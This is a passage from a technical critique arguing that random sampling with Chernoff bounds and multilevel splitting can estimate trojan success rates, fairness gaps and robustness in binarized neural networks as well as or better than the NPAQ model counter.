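Baluta and colleagues rejected random sampling. They argue that it gives reliable estimates only for common enough events, and that rare events, which occur in security problems, would require too many samples to be practical. The hardness result for approximate counting described earlier supports their argument, but it concerns the worst case, in which the fraction can be extremely small, and has little bearing on a fraction of 1%.

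The smallest trojan success rate in their results is 0.15%. Among 12,000 random images with the trigger, one would expect 18 hits:

> 12,000 × 0.0015 = 18

The estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true rate if there are between 10 and 32 hits. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, guarantees this with a probability of at least 80%, the same guarantee that NPAQ gives at its usual settings. Calculated exactly, the probability is about 98%, and about 4,000 images would be enough to reach 80%.

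One doesn't need to know the rate in advance. One can draw inputs until the 18th hit, then divide 18 by the number of draws. This estimate is also within a factor of 1.8 of the true rate about 98% of the time. Lower rates take more draws. The table shows the average number of draws and how long they take at a million inputs per second.

| True fraction | Draws for 18 hits | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
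| 11.1% | 162 | under a millisecond |
| 0.15% | 12,000 | 12 milliseconds |
| One in a million | 18 million | 18 seconds |
| One in a billion | 18 billion | 5 hours |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion) | 2 × 10¹³ | 229 days |
| 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | about 660,000 years |

Baluta and colleagues are right about the last two rows, but almost everything they measured belongs in the first two. Enumeration is infeasible for the trojan and fairness questions, but that isn't a reason to use a model counter, because 12,000 random draws are as informative about a set of 2⁹⁶ images as about one of 2³⁰.

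Larger samples would also have given much narrower error bounds. Testing a million random images on each of the 60 trojan networks would take about a minute in total. With 95% confidence, the relative error would be at most about 5% for a true rate of 0.15% and about 0.6% for a true rate of 10%. NPAQ's guarantee allows a relative error of 80%. Sampling would also have produced results for the five networks on which NPAQ timed out after 24 hours, and another 20 seconds would have been enough to measure the 20 networks before the attack, providing the missing baseline.

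A stricter guarantee for many results at once also takes little computation. If sampling continued until the 40th hit for each network, there would be a more than 95% chance that the estimates of all 55 trojan rates that NPAQ reported were within a factor of 1.8 of the true rates. At a rate of 0.15%, this takes about 27,000 images.

For fairness, sampling also avoids the problem of subtracting two estimates. A tester draws random valid records, copies each with the other gender and runs both versions through the network. The same pairs give the rises, the falls and the gap between them. For architecture 1 and gender, the estimated gap is 7.1 percentage points. A million pairs would give an estimate within about 0.06 points of the true gap with 95% confidence, while NPAQ's guarantee allows a range of 1.3 to 15.3 points.

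Sampling's one clear weakness in these experiments is that it couldn't show whether the share of cases in which divorce raises architecture 1's prediction, reported as 0.00%, is exactly zero. If a million random pairs included no such case, the share would be below three in a million with 95% confidence. Sampling can't prove that the share is zero without covering the whole set, but a yes/no verifier can, and so can a counter, up to its probability of failure.

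Many practical requirements allow a small failure rate, though. Drawing 299 inputs at random and finding no failures is enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Baluta and colleagues later turned to sampling with formal guarantees in *Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Networks*.

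Sampling also works with non-uniform distributions, but a model counter would need weighted counting to handle them. For example, trigger success on the test set is a sampling estimate that uses real digits instead of random noise. If the test set had MNIST's usual 10,000 images, the 77.70% reported for one network is accurate to within about 0.8 percentage points for similar digits.

### Rare events

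A model counter should have an advantage over sampling when the fraction is tiny and the set is far too large to enumerate, because NPAQ's running time and relative error bound don't get much worse as the fraction shrinks. But apart from the 0.00% figure, every trojan and fairness percentage in the 2019 results is at least 0.15%, so the results include no clear example of a rare event that NPAQ measured but sampling could not have measured.

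The robustness queries can't clearly show the counter's main advantage either, because their regions are small enough to check every input. Testing it would require a larger region, such as six flips in a 784-pixel image, and a network that fails on very few of the inputs.

Multilevel splitting, a common sampling method for rare events, replaces one very unlikely event with a series of likelier ones. Suppose we want to know how often a network labels a 7 as a 1. We draw random inputs and keep the half on which the network comes closest to outputting label 1. We then make slightly altered copies of these, discard any copy that falls below the level just reached, and again keep the best half. If the network first outputs label 1 after 40 halvings, the estimated fraction is about 2⁻⁴⁰. With 1,000 inputs per round and 20 alterations for each, this takes around 800,000 runs of the network, instead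 of 2 × 10¹³ with plain random sampling.

The estimate can be badly wrong if none of the altered copies land in some part of the input space where the network predicts label 1. BNNs add another difficulty because their scores are discrete. With 100 neurons in the last hidden layer, the difference between two class scores can take at most 101 values. Many inputs therefore tie, and it may be impossible to keep exactly half.

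Baluta and colleagues cite a method of this general type, from *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* by Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), and object that its results come without provable error bounds. NPAQ provides such bounds, and they hold however the adversarial inputs are distributed. This difference matters most for fractions too small to check by ordinary sampling, where an error would be hard to notice.
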